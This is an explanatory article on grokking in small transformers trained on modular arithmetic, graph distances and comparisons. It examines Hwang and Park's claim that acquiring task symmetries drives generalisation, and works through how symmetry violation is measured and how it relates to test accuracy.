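# Memorisation, symmetry and geometry in grokking: does test accuracy jump when a network acquires the task's symmetries?

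## Grokking and the claim of three stages

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network first learns to answer all its training examples correctly, while it still fails on other examples of the same kind. After much more training with no visible benefit, its answers on the unseen examples become correct too, often within a short stretch. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the effect in *Grokking* and named it with a word that the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined for very deep understanding. They found it by accident when a member of the team at OpenAI went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024).

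Neural networks usually fit their training examples and learn to generalise from them at about the same time. In grokking, a network fits the examples first and generalises later. This happens in networks small enough for researchers to inspect at every step, so they can study what changes inside the network during the delay. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that the network acquires the symmetries of its task and that this makes it generalise.

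### A table with gaps

Most grokking experiments use modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock 11 + 2 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In general (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p, and every possible question fits into a table with p rows and p columns. Here is the table for p = 5 with ten of its 25 answers missing:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
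|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | ? | ? | 3 |

Anyone who recognises addition can fill the gaps at once, but the network receives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as five unrelated symbols, and nothing in the input shows that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, because the only information about a symbol is how it appears with other symbols in the filled cells.

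Real experiments use a larger prime, often 97 (9,409 cells) or 113 (12,769 cells). The experimenter trains the network on a random share of the cells, called the training fraction. The remaining cells are the test set, which has no influence on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Because the table is finite, the experimenter can check every test cell, which gives a test accuracy with no sampling error.

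Researchers track both accuracy and loss. For each pair, the network outputs p scores, called logits, one per possible answer, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which the right answer has the highest probability. The loss, which training reduces, is here the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability of the right answer). Suppose that in the p = 5 table the right answer has a logit of 2 and the other four have 0. The right answer's probability is then e²/(e² + 4), about 0.65, and the loss is 0.43. Doubling all the logits raises the probability to 0.93 and lowers the loss to 0.07, but the network's answer stays the same. A network with perfect training accuracy can therefore still lower its loss, so its weights keep changing. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once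 a network has fitted its training set, this kind of scaling dominates the updates.

The network can only compute with numbers, so its first layer stores an embedding for each symbol, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used vectors of 128 numbers, so their 113 symbols were points in a 128-dimensional space. The points start at random positions and move during training. Researchers who describe the geometry of a network that has learned modular addition usually mean the arrangement of these points.

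Weight decay also pulls each weight towards zero at every training step. In AdamW, the training algorithm that most of these studies use, decay reduces a weight w by ηλw per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With the common settings η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay removes a thousandth of the weight per step, so a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss halves in about 700 steps.

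### What a run looks like

Power and colleagues open their report with a run on division mod 97, using half the table for training. (Among nonzero numbers, division mod 97 is subtraction mod 96 with the symbols renamed, so the choice of operation matters less than it seems.) Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell, so the network was still changing while test accuracy was nearly flat. The researchers deliberately made the case extreme, switching off weight decay and allowing a million steps, to show how late generalisation can begin.

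The delay before test accuracy rises depends heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the cells in the training set, reducing that share by one percentage point lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. With large training sets, training and test accuracy rise more or less together, so there is no grokking.

Later work has mostly settled on a milder version. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the table for p = 113 with a weight decay of 1. It fitted the roughly 3,800 training pairs quickly, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through them. In the transformer runs in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Chopra, 2026), every network fitted its training data within 250 steps,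 while test accuracy first reached 95% between steps 6,500 and 21,000, depending on the run.

The 95% threshold is a convention. Power and colleagues measured how long their runs took to reach 99%. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, counts a run as grokked once it reaches 70% in two consecutive evaluations, and Hwang and Park reserve the word generalisation for perfect test accuracy. The threshold hardly matters for deciding whether a network grokked, but it matters a good deal for deciding whether grokking came before or after some other change, since a network might pass 95% thousands of steps before it gets its last cell right.

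Weight decay strongly affects grokking. On the permutation table, Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other interventions. Ootani trained networks of three sizes on a small addition task at three strengths of weight decay, with twelve runs for each combination. At a decay of 0.01, ten of the twelve runs with the smallest network grokked within the budget, as did eight with the middle one and one with the largest. At 0.1 and 0.3, all of the runs did. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that the full sequence of early overfitting, long failure and eventual success occurs even in linear regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay, and that suitable settings can lengthen the delay or remove it.

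Weight decay often decides whether a network groks in practice, but grokking can happen without it. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions), yet the million-step run had none and still grokked. Prieto and colleagues explain the difference by rounding error. Without weight decay, the logits keep growing until the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero, and learning stalls. With a small training set this happens before test accuracy rises, while a larger one lets the network get further before it stalls. When they replaced the softmax with a function less prone to this rounding error, networks trained on 40% of the p = 113 table grokked without weight decay.

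### Addition on a circle

A network that has grokked modular addition must have found a method that works for cells of the addition table outside its training set, typically one that represents the numbers as points on a circle.

The five symbols of the small table can be placed at equal distances around a circle, with 0 at 0°, 1 at 72°, 2 at 144°, 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. The empty cell for 3 + 4 can then be filled by adding the two angles. The sum is 504°, which is one full turn of 360° plus 144°, the position of 2. This is the correct answer, since 7 mod 5 = 2. The same method fills all 25 cells, so if the 15 visible answers are enough to move the five points into position, the ten missing answers can be worked out from those positions.

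The embedding sends a to the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)), where the whole number k is the frequency. The example above has k = 1. With k = 2, each symbol is 144° past the previous one, and the order around the circle becomes 0, 3, 1, 4, 2. Addition still works. For example, 3 is now at 72° and 4 at 216°, and their sum, 288°, is the new position of 2.

A network does not need to handle angles as such. Writing w for 2πk/p, it can use the school identity

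cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and its partner for the sine, and then score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). The score has its maximum, 1, exactly when c is the right answer. For p = 5 and k = 1 the runners-up get 0.31, a comfortable margin. For p = 113 they get 0.998, which is too close for comfort, and this is where extra frequencies help. A wrong answer that sits next to the right one on one circle is far from it on another, so the sum of the scores leaves only the right answer high. Nanda and colleagues took their trained transformer apart and found this scheme inside, with five frequencies out of a possible 56 doing the work. "The circle" is therefore shorthand for several circles in the same set of embeddings.

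An experiment in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a circle contributes. They put the symbols for p = 67 on a circle by hand and trained only the rest of a small network, which reached perfect accuracy with only five neurons. The pattern also appears without a separate embedding layer. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) fed the symbols directly to the neurons of a two-layer network and found the cosines in the neurons' own weights, with one frequency per neuron.

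Networks with the same circular arrangement can compute the answer in different ways. Quanta Magazine describes a second method, the "pizza" algorithm, in which some networks find the line that bisects the angle between the two inputs. Still, the positions of the points are the most visible difference between a network that has grokked and one that has memorised, and many accounts of grokking start from them.

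### The claim

Hwang and Park think these accounts don't explain the shape itself. Weight decay may favour a compact arrangement, but that doesn't explain why addition produces a circle. They attribute the shape to the task's symmetries, which are identities that the correct answers obey. Addition has a + b = b + a, so the missing cell for 0 + 3 in the table above must hold the same number as the visible cell for 3 + 0. It also has (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). A network that has merely memorised need not satisfy either identity. A network's symmetry violation is the amount by which its predictions disagree on inputs that these identities make equal.

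Hwang and Park divide training into three stages. During memorisation, the network fits the training set. During symmetry acquisition, the training loss is already close to zero, but the symmetry violation falls. During geometric organisation, weight decay becomes the dominant influence, and the embeddings contract into a low-dimensional shape that mirrors the task, such as the circle. On their account, test accuracy becomes perfect during symmetry acquisition. Nanda and colleagues had earlier divided training differently, according to the growth of the circle-based computation and the removal of memorised answers. Hwang and Park use nearly the same network for modular addition, with p = 113, a training fraction of 0.3 and a weight decay of 1. They extend their account to five other modular operations, to distances between points in a graph, and to comparisons of people by attributes such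 as age and height.

The account makes claims about order, timing and cause. The claim about order is that the network first fits the training data, then its symmetry violation falls, and then its embeddings contract. Hwang and Park allow for some overlap. They note in a footnote that the geometry can arise near the end of symmetry acquisition, and in the lay summary of *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, generalisation comes before the geometric structures are "fully formed". That wording is compatible with a circle that is half formed when test accuracy rises, but a circle that was already complete when the symmetry violation began to fall would contradict the claim about order.

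Timing concerns when in the sequence test accuracy becomes perfect. The order of the stages could be right and the timing wrong if a network acquired the symmetries, kept failing on part of the test set, and reached 100% only as its embeddings contracted. The timing could also be right and the order wrong if test accuracy became perfect just as the symmetry violation fell, but the network's circle had already been in place for thousands of steps.

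The word "drives" in the title means that acquiring the symmetries causes generalisation. Neither of the other claims establishes this. Suppose a network builds its circle for some unrelated reason and its answers become correct. Since correct answers obey a + b = b + a, its symmetry violation would also fall. Symmetry and accuracy would then improve together without either causing the other. Conversely, training a network to respect the symmetries might make it generalise sooner even if the stages came in some other order in ordinary runs.

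The three claims therefore need separate tests. Measurements at many points along ordinary training runs can settle the claims about order and timing. Testing the claim about cause requires interventions, in which an experimenter imposes a symmetry on a network, or withholds it, and measures the effect on test accuracy.

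## Task symmetries, how their violation is measured, and what they imply about accuracy

The claims about order and timing depend on when a network's symmetry violation falls. Hwang and Park compute the violation in much the same way for every task. They pick two routes to the same correct answer, record the probabilities the network gives to the possible answers on each route, and measure the gap between the two sets. For a + b = b + a, the routes are the input pairs (a, b) and (b, a).

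They measure the gap with the symmetric KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, the ordinary KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c)·ln(P(c)/Q(c)),

where the sum runs over the possible answers c. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and large when P gives a high probability to an answer that Q almost rules out. Exchanging P and Q usually changes the result, so Hwang and Park average KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P). The average equals

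½ Σ (P(c) − Q(c))·(ln P(c) − ln Q(c)),

which is easier to work out by hand.

### Four identities and their formulas

| Task | Identity | The two predictions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Commutativity: a + b = b + a | for (a, b) and for (b, a) |
| Modular addition | Associativity: (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) | for (a + b, c) and for (a, b + c) |
| Distances in a graph | Triangle equality: d(a, c) = d(a, b) + d(b, c) if b is on a shortest path | for d(a, c), and for the sum of d(a, b) and d(b, c) |
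| Comparing people | Transitivity: a > b and b > c imply a > c | for a against c directly, and by way of b |

An older measure of commutativity, the "abelian test" in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023), is the share of pairs for which the network's highest-scoring answer is the same for a + b and b + a. (An abelian group is a commutative one.) The KL divergence also reflects the network's confidence, so it can change when the abelian test does not. Suppose a network for p = 5 gives the right answer a probability of 0.65 for (1, 4) and 0.93 for (4, 1), and divides the rest equally among the other answers. It passes the abelian test on that pair, but its violation is 0.28.

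Confidence affects the violation even more when the two answers differ. Suppose the network's top answer is 0 for (1, 4) and 3 for (4, 1). If the top answer has a logit of 2 in each case and the others have 0, the violation is 1.1, but raising the top logit to 10 increases it to 10. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network has fitted its examples, training mostly scales up the logits, so the violation can rise during that period without any change in the network's answers.

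At the other extreme, a network that gives every answer the same probability on every input has no violation. Similarly, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* that for the first few passes through the data their models tended to predict the same wrong answer for every pair, which made them look highly commutative. A low violation is therefore informative only once the network has fitted its training set. An average over thousands of pairs can also hide a few large violations, so it helps that Hwang and Park also record the largest violation on any single instance.

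Associativity is harder to test, because the network takes only two inputs and (a + b) + c needs two steps. Hwang and Park describe comparing "predictions along algebraically equivalent computation paths", but they do not specify whether the second step uses the true value of a + b or the network's prediction of it. Suppose a = 2, b = 4 and c = 1, with p = 5. With true inner sums, the experimenter compares the network's predictions for (1, 1) and (2, 0). With predicted inner sums, the network's outputs for 2 + 4 and 4 + 1 become inputs to the second step. If it wrongly outputs 3 for 2 + 4, the comparison is between (3, 1) and (2, 0), which have different correct answers.

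Some of the six modular operations break one or both laws. Subtraction breaks both, since 3 − 1 differs from 1 − 3, and (5 − 3) − 1 is 1 while 5 − (3 − 1) is 3. The squared sum (x + y)² is commutative but not associative. The operation x + xy + y satisfies both laws because it equals (x + 1)(y + 1) − 1, which is multiplication with the symbols renamed.

When an operation breaks a law, Hwang and Park substitute what they call a proxy identity. For subtraction, a − b = −(b − a) can replace commutativity, and (a − b) − c = (a − c) − b can replace associativity. To test the first, the experimenter compares the predictions for (a, b) with those for (b, a) after relabelling every answer c as −c. For the squared sum, the inner step can be ordinary addition, because (a + b, c) and (a, b + c) have the same total and therefore the same square.

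The triangle equality concerns distances in a graph, where d(a, c) is the number of edges on a shortest path from a to c. Hwang and Park sample triples in which b lies on such a path, so d(a, b) + d(b, c) = d(a, c). The network outputs a probability for each possible distance, so they convolve its distributions for d(a, b) and d(b, c), which gives the distribution of the sum as if the two distances were independent. Suppose the network puts 0.9 on d(a, b) = 2 and 0.1 on 3, and puts 0.8 on d(b, c) = 1 and 0.2 on 2. The sum is then 3 with probability 0.72, 4 with probability 0.26 and 5 with probability 0.02. The violation is the divergence between this distribution and the network's direct prediction for d(a, c). (Hwang and Park call the divergence symmetric, although the formula they print has only one direction.) The experimenter must know the true distances to pick the triples, so the test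 uses the correct answers.

For comparisons, Hwang and Park start from the log-odds ℓ, the difference between the network's logits for "greater" and "less". The function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) turns log-odds into a probability. The test compares σ(ℓ_ac), the direct prediction for a against c, with σ(ℓ_ab + ℓ_bc). The idea of adding log-odds comes from the Bradley–Terry model of contests, in which each competitor has a score and the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two competitors' scores.

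This condition is stricter than transitivity. Suppose a is taller than b and b is taller than c, and the network gives log-odds of 2 to the right answer in all three comparisons. Each right answer then has a probability of 0.88, and the three answers are transitive. But the test compares σ(2) = 0.88 with σ(4) = 0.98 and records a violation of 0.10. To score zero, the network would have to be more confident about a and c than about either of the other pairs. The test does distinguish this case from a real breach of transitivity, since changing the log-odds for a and c to −2 gives a violation of 2.6. Still, raising all three log-odds from 2 to 10 lowers the violation from 0.10 to 0.0002 without changing any answer. Log-odds of 0 in all three comparisons also score zero, although the network then gives both possible answers equal probability.

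### The invariance group of modular addition

Mathematicians often use "symmetry" in a narrower sense, to mean a transformation of the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. All such transformations together form the task's invariance group. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) uses this sense and describes the group for modular addition.

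Suppose a transformation renames the first input as π(a) and the second as ρ(b), where π and ρ are any two reorderings of the p symbols. The sum stays the same only if π(a) + ρ(b) = a + b for all a and b. Setting b = 0 gives π(a) = a − ρ(0), so π adds the same constant, k, to every symbol, and ρ must subtract it. This gives p shifts,

(a, b) → (a + k, b − k),

counting the one with k = 0, which changes nothing. If the transformation also exchanges the two inputs, there are p more,

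(a, b) → (b − k, a + k),

and the one with k = 0 is the ordinary swap. Together the 2p transformations form the dihedral group, the same group as the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with p sides. The count leaves out transformations that mix the two inputs. The map (a, b) → (2a, b − a) keeps the sum too, but its second output depends on both a and b.

In the addition table, the shift with k = 1 moves each cell one row down and one column to the left, wrapping round at the edges. Repeating it takes a cell through all p cells with the same answer. For p = 5, it takes 0 + 2 to 1 + 1, then to 2 + 0, 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. The ordinary swap reflects the table in its main diagonal and leaves cells on the diagonal, such as 1 + 1, in place. Subtraction has an equivalent group. Its shifts add the same k to both inputs, and (a, b) → (−b, −a) replaces the swap.

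Of Hwang and Park's four identities, only commutativity is an invariance in this sense, and it accounts for just one of the 2p transformations. The triangle equality and transitivity relate the answers to three different questions, so no single transformation of an input expresses them. (The graph task has invariances as well. On a ring of 64 nodes, moving both nodes the same number of places leaves their distance unchanged. The triangle equality does not test for that.)

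Whether the associativity test covers the shifts depends on the inner sum. With true inner sums, the test compares (a + b, c) with (a, b + c). Adding b to the first input of (a, b + c) and subtracting it from the second gives (a + b, c), so the test compares a pair with its shift by b. As b runs through all its values, the test covers every shift, and so directly measures how much the network's predictions vary among pairs with the same answer. This makes the commutativity test redundant in principle, because (b, a) is the shift of (a, b) by b − a, and a network whose predictions never changed under any shift would be commutative.

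The reverse doesn't hold, because commutativity connects each pair to at most one of the 112 other pairs with the same answer when p = 113. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) describes swapped pairs as a sparse sample of the pairs that share an answer. With p = 97 and 30% of the table in the training set, Howe found that only 31% of training pairs had their swap in the training set too.

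### What follows from memorisation plus a symmetry

Suppose a network has memorised its training pairs, always gives the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a), and otherwise guesses. In the p = 5 table with ten missing answers, it can get 0 + 3 from 3 + 0, and four others the same way (1 + 4, 2 + 0, 4 + 0 and 4 + 2). The answers to 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 are both missing, so commutativity only requires them to match, and both can be wrong. The same is true of 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. The last missing answer is 1 + 1, which the network has to guess because swapping the numbers gives the same sum.

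On a large table with a random training set, this network's test accuracy is about equal to the training fraction. With p = 113 and a training fraction of 0.3, each test pair off the diagonal has a 30% chance that its swap is in the training set. A pair on the diagonal is its own swap, so commutativity doesn't help there. The expected test accuracy is 29.7%, or 30.4% counting lucky guesses, even though the network's commutativity violation is zero.

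Tomàs and colleagues built a kernel machine that behaves this way. It predicts the answer for a new pair by combining the answers to training pairs according to their similarity to it, which is determined by a matrix of learned features. They started with a matrix from an earlier run that had learned only the ordinary swap, and trained the model on half of the table for p = 29. The model memorised the training pairs and got a test pair right exactly when its swap was in the training set. When they used a matrix for the swap with k = 10, the test pairs it got right were instead the reflections of training pairs in the corresponding diagonal. A kernel machine isn't a neural network, and the starting matrix fixed the outcome in advance, but the model shows that memorisation plus commutativity is a possible state with a recognisable pattern of errors.

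To look for that pattern in neural networks, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports test accuracy separately for "mirror" and "no-mirror" pairs. For a mirror pair, the training set contains the same two inputs in swapped order, so commutativity is enough to answer it. To score well above chance on no-mirror pairs, a network must have learned more of the rule than commutativity.

Full invariance under shifts has a much stronger consequence, because together with memorisation it gives a test accuracy of 100% if every answer occurs in the training set. The network then gives the same answer to all pairs with the same sum, so one memorised pair fixes the answer for the rest. In the p = 5 table, the answer 2 is visible only at 0 + 2, and that cell determines the four other cells where 2 belongs. With p = 113 and a training fraction of 0.3, the chance that a given answer never occurs in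 the training set is about 0.7^113, or 3 in a billion billion.

If the associativity test uses the network's own inner sums, the conclusion is the same, provided the network obeys the law without exception, but the argument is longer. Write f(a, b) for the network's answer. The cell 1 + 1 is missing from the p = 5 table, but 2 + 4 = 1 is visible, so f(1, 1) must equal f(f(2, 4), 1). By associativity, this equals f(2, f(4, 1)). The table shows that 4 + 1 = 0, which leaves f(2, 0). By commutativity, that equals f(0, 2), which the table shows is 2. The network must therefore answer 2, and the argument uses no shifts or true sums. Similar chains determine the other missing cells.

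For p = 113, a test cell a + b follows in this way if there is some y for which the training set contains (a − y, y), (y, b) and (a − y, y + b). When the training set is 30% of the table, each y has a 0.3³, or 2.7%, chance of meeting this condition. There are about 110 useful values of y, so at least one works for about 95% of the test cells. Those cells can then be used to derive the rest, and a second pass fills practically everything. So if a network has memorised the training set and is perfectly associative, it can't fail on a substantial part of the test set.

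The graph task works similarly. If the training set contains d(a, b) = 3 and d(b, c) = 4, and b lies on a shortest path from a to c, the triangle equality gives d(a, c) = 7. The equality also gives d(b, c) if the other two distances are known. Transitivity is weaker because in a strict ranking no one stands between two neighbours. If the training set never compares two neighbours directly, a network can put them in the wrong order without breaking transitivity. The proposition that Hwang and Park prove about the geometry of this task assumes that every neighbouring pair is already in the right order.

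### Operations that obey the laws but are not addition

These results all depend on the memorised examples. Without them, commutativity and associativity barely narrow down which operation a network computes. An operation that always answers 0 satisfies both laws, and so does min(x, y), which returns the smaller input, since the minimum of three numbers doesn't depend on the order of comparison. Both operations would show zero violation on every test that computes the inner sum from the network's own answers, whichever way it does so. With true inner sums, the constant operation still shows zero violation but min(x, y) does not, because pairs with the same sum can have different minima, such as (1, 1) and (2, 0) for p = 5.

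Associativity is one of three conditions in the usual definition of a group. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2024) lists the other two. There must be an identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged, as 0 does in addition. Every element must also have an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity. The constant operation has no identity. For min(x, y) on the symbols 0 to p − 1, the largest symbol is the identity, but no smaller symbol has an inverse.

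Requiring those two conditions as well would still not single out addition. Renaming the symbols of an addition table consistently gives another table that obeys all the group laws and commutativity. There are 30 such tables on five symbols, and the laws do not distinguish the right one from the others. For distances in a graph, a network that output 0 for every input would satisfy the triangle equality perfectly.

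A network that has memorised the training examples cannot be computing these operations, because they contradict nearly all of those examples. For instance, the constant operation agrees with fewer than 1% of the cells in the p = 113 table. Low violation therefore supports the three-stage account only when training accuracy is also high, as the account requires.

### How much of the timing claim is true by definition

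Perfect accuracy implies the symmetries without requiring memorised examples or a special choice of p. Correct answers obey all the identities, whether a network computes them on circles or stores all 12,769 in a look-up table. Kvinge and colleagues make this point about their "symmetric consistency", the share of test pairs for which a model gives the same answer when the inputs are swapped. Any model with 100% test accuracy scores 1, "even if it is simply a look-up table".

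So a network's highest-scoring answers must have the task's symmetries by the time it reaches perfect accuracy. If Hwang and Park had counted disagreements between those answers, part of their timing claim would hold for any network. It is not quite guaranteed under their KL measure, because two correct predictions can differ in confidence, as in the example with a violation of 0.28. Test accuracy could reach 100% while the violation was still well above zero.

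The link to accuracy is even tighter if the associativity test uses true inner sums. The test then compares the network's answers for two roughly random cells that have the same correct answer. Suppose the network has fitted its training set, which contains 30% of all pairs, and gets a share e of the test pairs wrong. With a probability of about 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, one cell is a training cell and the other a test cell. The training answer is right, so the two answers disagree whenever the test answer is wrong. The share of disagreements is thus at least 0.42e. It is at most 1.4e, because two answers can disagree only if at least one is wrong, and each cell has a probability of 0.7e of being a test cell with a wrong answer.

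So if 1% of the comparisons disagree, the test error is at most 2.4%, and if the test error is 1%, at most 1.4% of the comparisons disagree. The number of disagreements is therefore little more than another measure of test error, and the fact that both fall together is no evidence about how the network generalises. KL divergence gives more weight to confident disagreements than to less confident ones, so its curve need not have the same shape. But either measure of violation should fall near the rise in test accuracy in almost any network that eventually generalises, whatever happens inside it.

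The violation tends to fall later with predicted inner sums, also for reasons of arithmetic. Each comparison uses four of the network's answers, and a mistake in any of them can make the two results disagree. Suppose the network gets half of its test pairs right, so that it answers 65% of the whole table correctly, and its mistakes are scattered at random. About 82% of the comparisons then disagree, compared with about 58% when true inner sums are used. Plots of the two measures would therefore show associativity appearing at different times in the same run.

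A commutativity test can add information beyond test accuracy, but only for some swapped pairs, (a, b) and (b, a). At a training fraction of 0.3, about 9% of these pairs have both members in the training set, and the two answers agree once the network has memorised them. Another 42% have one member in the training set, and once the network has memorised it, the answers agree only if the network gets the test member right. The remaining 49% have both members in the test set, and only in this group can the network give the same answer twice and be wrong both times. The abelian test in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* runs on training examples, so it leaves out this last group, and once the network has fitted those examples, any failure is a wrong answer to an example outside the training set.

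Kvinge and colleagues use this last group to measure symmetric consistency. As a control, they also compute "equal value consistency", the share of test pairs with the same correct answer, whether or not they are swaps, to which the network gives the same answer. The two measures should rise together if the network is only becoming more accurate, so an earlier rise in symmetric consistency reflects something specific to commutativity. In a stricter test, they remove every pair containing a chosen symbol from the training set, then measure whether the network gives the same answer to both orders of those pairs. Because the network has not trained on any sums with that symbol, accuracy is unlikely to explain the agreement.

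The size of the violation at the moment of perfect accuracy is therefore the least informative part of the record. It is more useful to check whether the network learns commutativity before the rest of the rule. If it did so well before, its test accuracy would plateau at about 30%, with nearly every mirror pair right and nearly every no-mirror pair wrong, and its commutativity violation would be close to zero during the plateau. The definitions do not require this stage. They also allow a network to learn the whole rule at once, in which case accuracy on the mirror and no-mirror pairs would rise together. Nor do they constrain the embeddings, so the circle could form before or after the violation falls.

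## Whether symmetry violation falls when test accuracy rises

Hwang and Park tested their account on arithmetic, distances in graphs and comparisons of people, fourteen tasks in all. They recorded symmetry violation and test accuracy throughout training. The network is always a one-layer transformer with embeddings of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons, and they trained it with AdamW for up to 100,000 passes through the training set. The training fraction and the weight decay depend on the kind of task:

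| | Modular arithmetic (p = 113) | Distances in a graph | Comparing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | a + b, a − b, (a + b)², (a + b)³, a × b, a + ab + b | a ring and a path of 64 nodes, a 7 × 7 cylinder, lattices of 7 × 7 and 7 × 7 × 7 nodes, a hypercube with 128 corners | 49 people in a 7 × 7 grid of attributes, 27 people in a 3 × 3 × 3 grid |
| **Training fraction** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Weight decay** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

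Hwang and Park report the same three stages in all fourteen tasks, with test accuracy becoming perfect as the violation falls, so the pattern isn't limited to addition. But correct answers obey the identities in every one of these tasks, so a low violation at the end of a successful run is almost guaranteed, however many tasks are tested. The violation's behaviour before test accuracy rises is more informative, and it depends on which inputs the experimenter uses.

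For graphs and comparisons, Hwang and Park sample triples from the whole graph or ranking, not just from training pairs. In the graph tasks, the training set holds 80% of the pairs, so it includes all three distances for about half of the triples (0.8³ = 0.51). A network that has only memorised already satisfies the triangle equality on those triples, so the average violation should drop substantially during memorisation. In the comparison tasks, the training set holds 20% of the pairs and includes all three for less than 1% of triples (0.2³ = 0.008), so nearly the whole measure depends on test pairs.

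In these tasks, the violation is not a practical substitute for test accuracy, because choosing the triples requires the true distances or ranks, and anyone who has those can compute test accuracy directly. But an experimenter can check commutativity without knowing the answers, by comparing the predictions for (a, b) and (b, a).

### The soft threshold

Hwang and Park also looked for a level of violation that separates solved from unsolved runs. They trained 20 networks per task from different random seeds and plotted each run at various points in training. Solved runs consistently had lower violations than unsolved ones, and Hwang and Park call the boundary a "soft threshold". In the appendix, they repeat the comparison using the largest violation on any single instance.

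Using the largest violation makes the measure almost equivalent to a check for remaining errors. Suppose a network for p = 113 gives its top answer a logit of 10 and all others 0, and gets one of the 12,769 cells wrong. Comparing that cell with a correct one that has the same sum gives a violation of about 10. If instead every cell is right but the network gives one right answer a probability of 0.99 and another 0.999, the violation between those two is 0.01, a thousand times smaller. Hwang and Park count a run as solved only at 100% test accuracy, so every unsolved run has at least one wrong cell. If the network is confident in its wrong answer, and the cell it is compared with is right, the largest violation will be high. If the last error is nearly a tie between two answers, the violation would be much smaller, which may be why the threshold is soft.

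The colouring of the points also affects what the plots can show. In the main text, colour indicates whether a run ultimately generalises, but in the appendix it indicates whether the run has reached 100% by that point in training. A run that reaches 100% after 10,000 passes would therefore count as a success at 2,000 passes in the main text, but as a failure in the appendix. Only the main-text colouring could support a forecast, because it lets the experimenter compare violations while the outcome is still open.

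The first rule fits poorly with the three-stage account, though, in which every run goes through a period when it has memorised the training set and its violation is high. Runs that later succeed would contribute many high-violation points from that period, all in the colour for success, so a threshold would separate the colours only if all the points came from late in training. The appendix rule avoids this problem, but the plot then relates violation to accuracy at the same moment.

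Under the appendix rule, many other quantities would also separate the colours, the simplest being the number of training steps. In Chopra's transformer runs, labelling every run unsolved before step 6,500 and solved after step 21,000 would nearly always be correct, at least by the 95% standard, without examining the network. A useful diagnostic has to distinguish solved from unsolved runs at the same step. Testing it also requires runs that fail, which may be scarce, since Hwang and Park report that their model reliably reaches perfect test accuracy even without weight decay.

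The appendix doesn't report the threshold's numerical value, any test of it on new runs, or how many steps pass between a run crossing the threshold and generalising. In March 2026 Hwang and Park described their measure as a diagnostic that "anticipates the onset of generalization". In their later abstract for ICML, they call it a "symmetry-based criterion for generalization", which fits the evidence better because it doesn't imply advance warning.

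### Commutativity on the training pairs

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang tracked only commutativity. They trained a one-layer transformer, with nearly the same architecture as Hwang and Park's, on 30% of the table for p = 113. In ordinary training, the network did not completely pass their test of commutativity on the training pairs until it grokked. They had expected it to learn this easy rule before the full task.

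Once the network has memorised the training set, it scores at least 31% or so, the share of training pairs whose swap is also a training pair. Its score is therefore about 31% plus 69% of its accuracy on mirror pairs, the test pairs whose swap is in the training set. A network can score below 100% and still get many mirror pairs right. If it got 80% of them right, it would score about 86%.

Tan and Huang obtained a different order by adding random noise to the embeddings during training. The network then passed the abelian test right after it had fitted the training set, and it generalised sooner than in ordinary training. If it had learned only commutativity by then, its test accuracy should have paused at about 30%. Accuracy did rise in steps. Tan and Huang suggest that the network memorised first and generalised later, but they leave a detailed study for future work. Measuring accuracy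 separately for mirror and no-mirror pairs would show whether the network had learned only commutativity at one of those steps.

They also measured the distance between the logits for a + b and b + a. In ordinary training it fell to zero and stayed there. In the noisy runs it fluctuated after test accuracy reached 100%, although the top answers for the two orders still agreed. A threshold set on ordinary runs for a logit-based measure might therefore misclassify a network that makes no mistakes.

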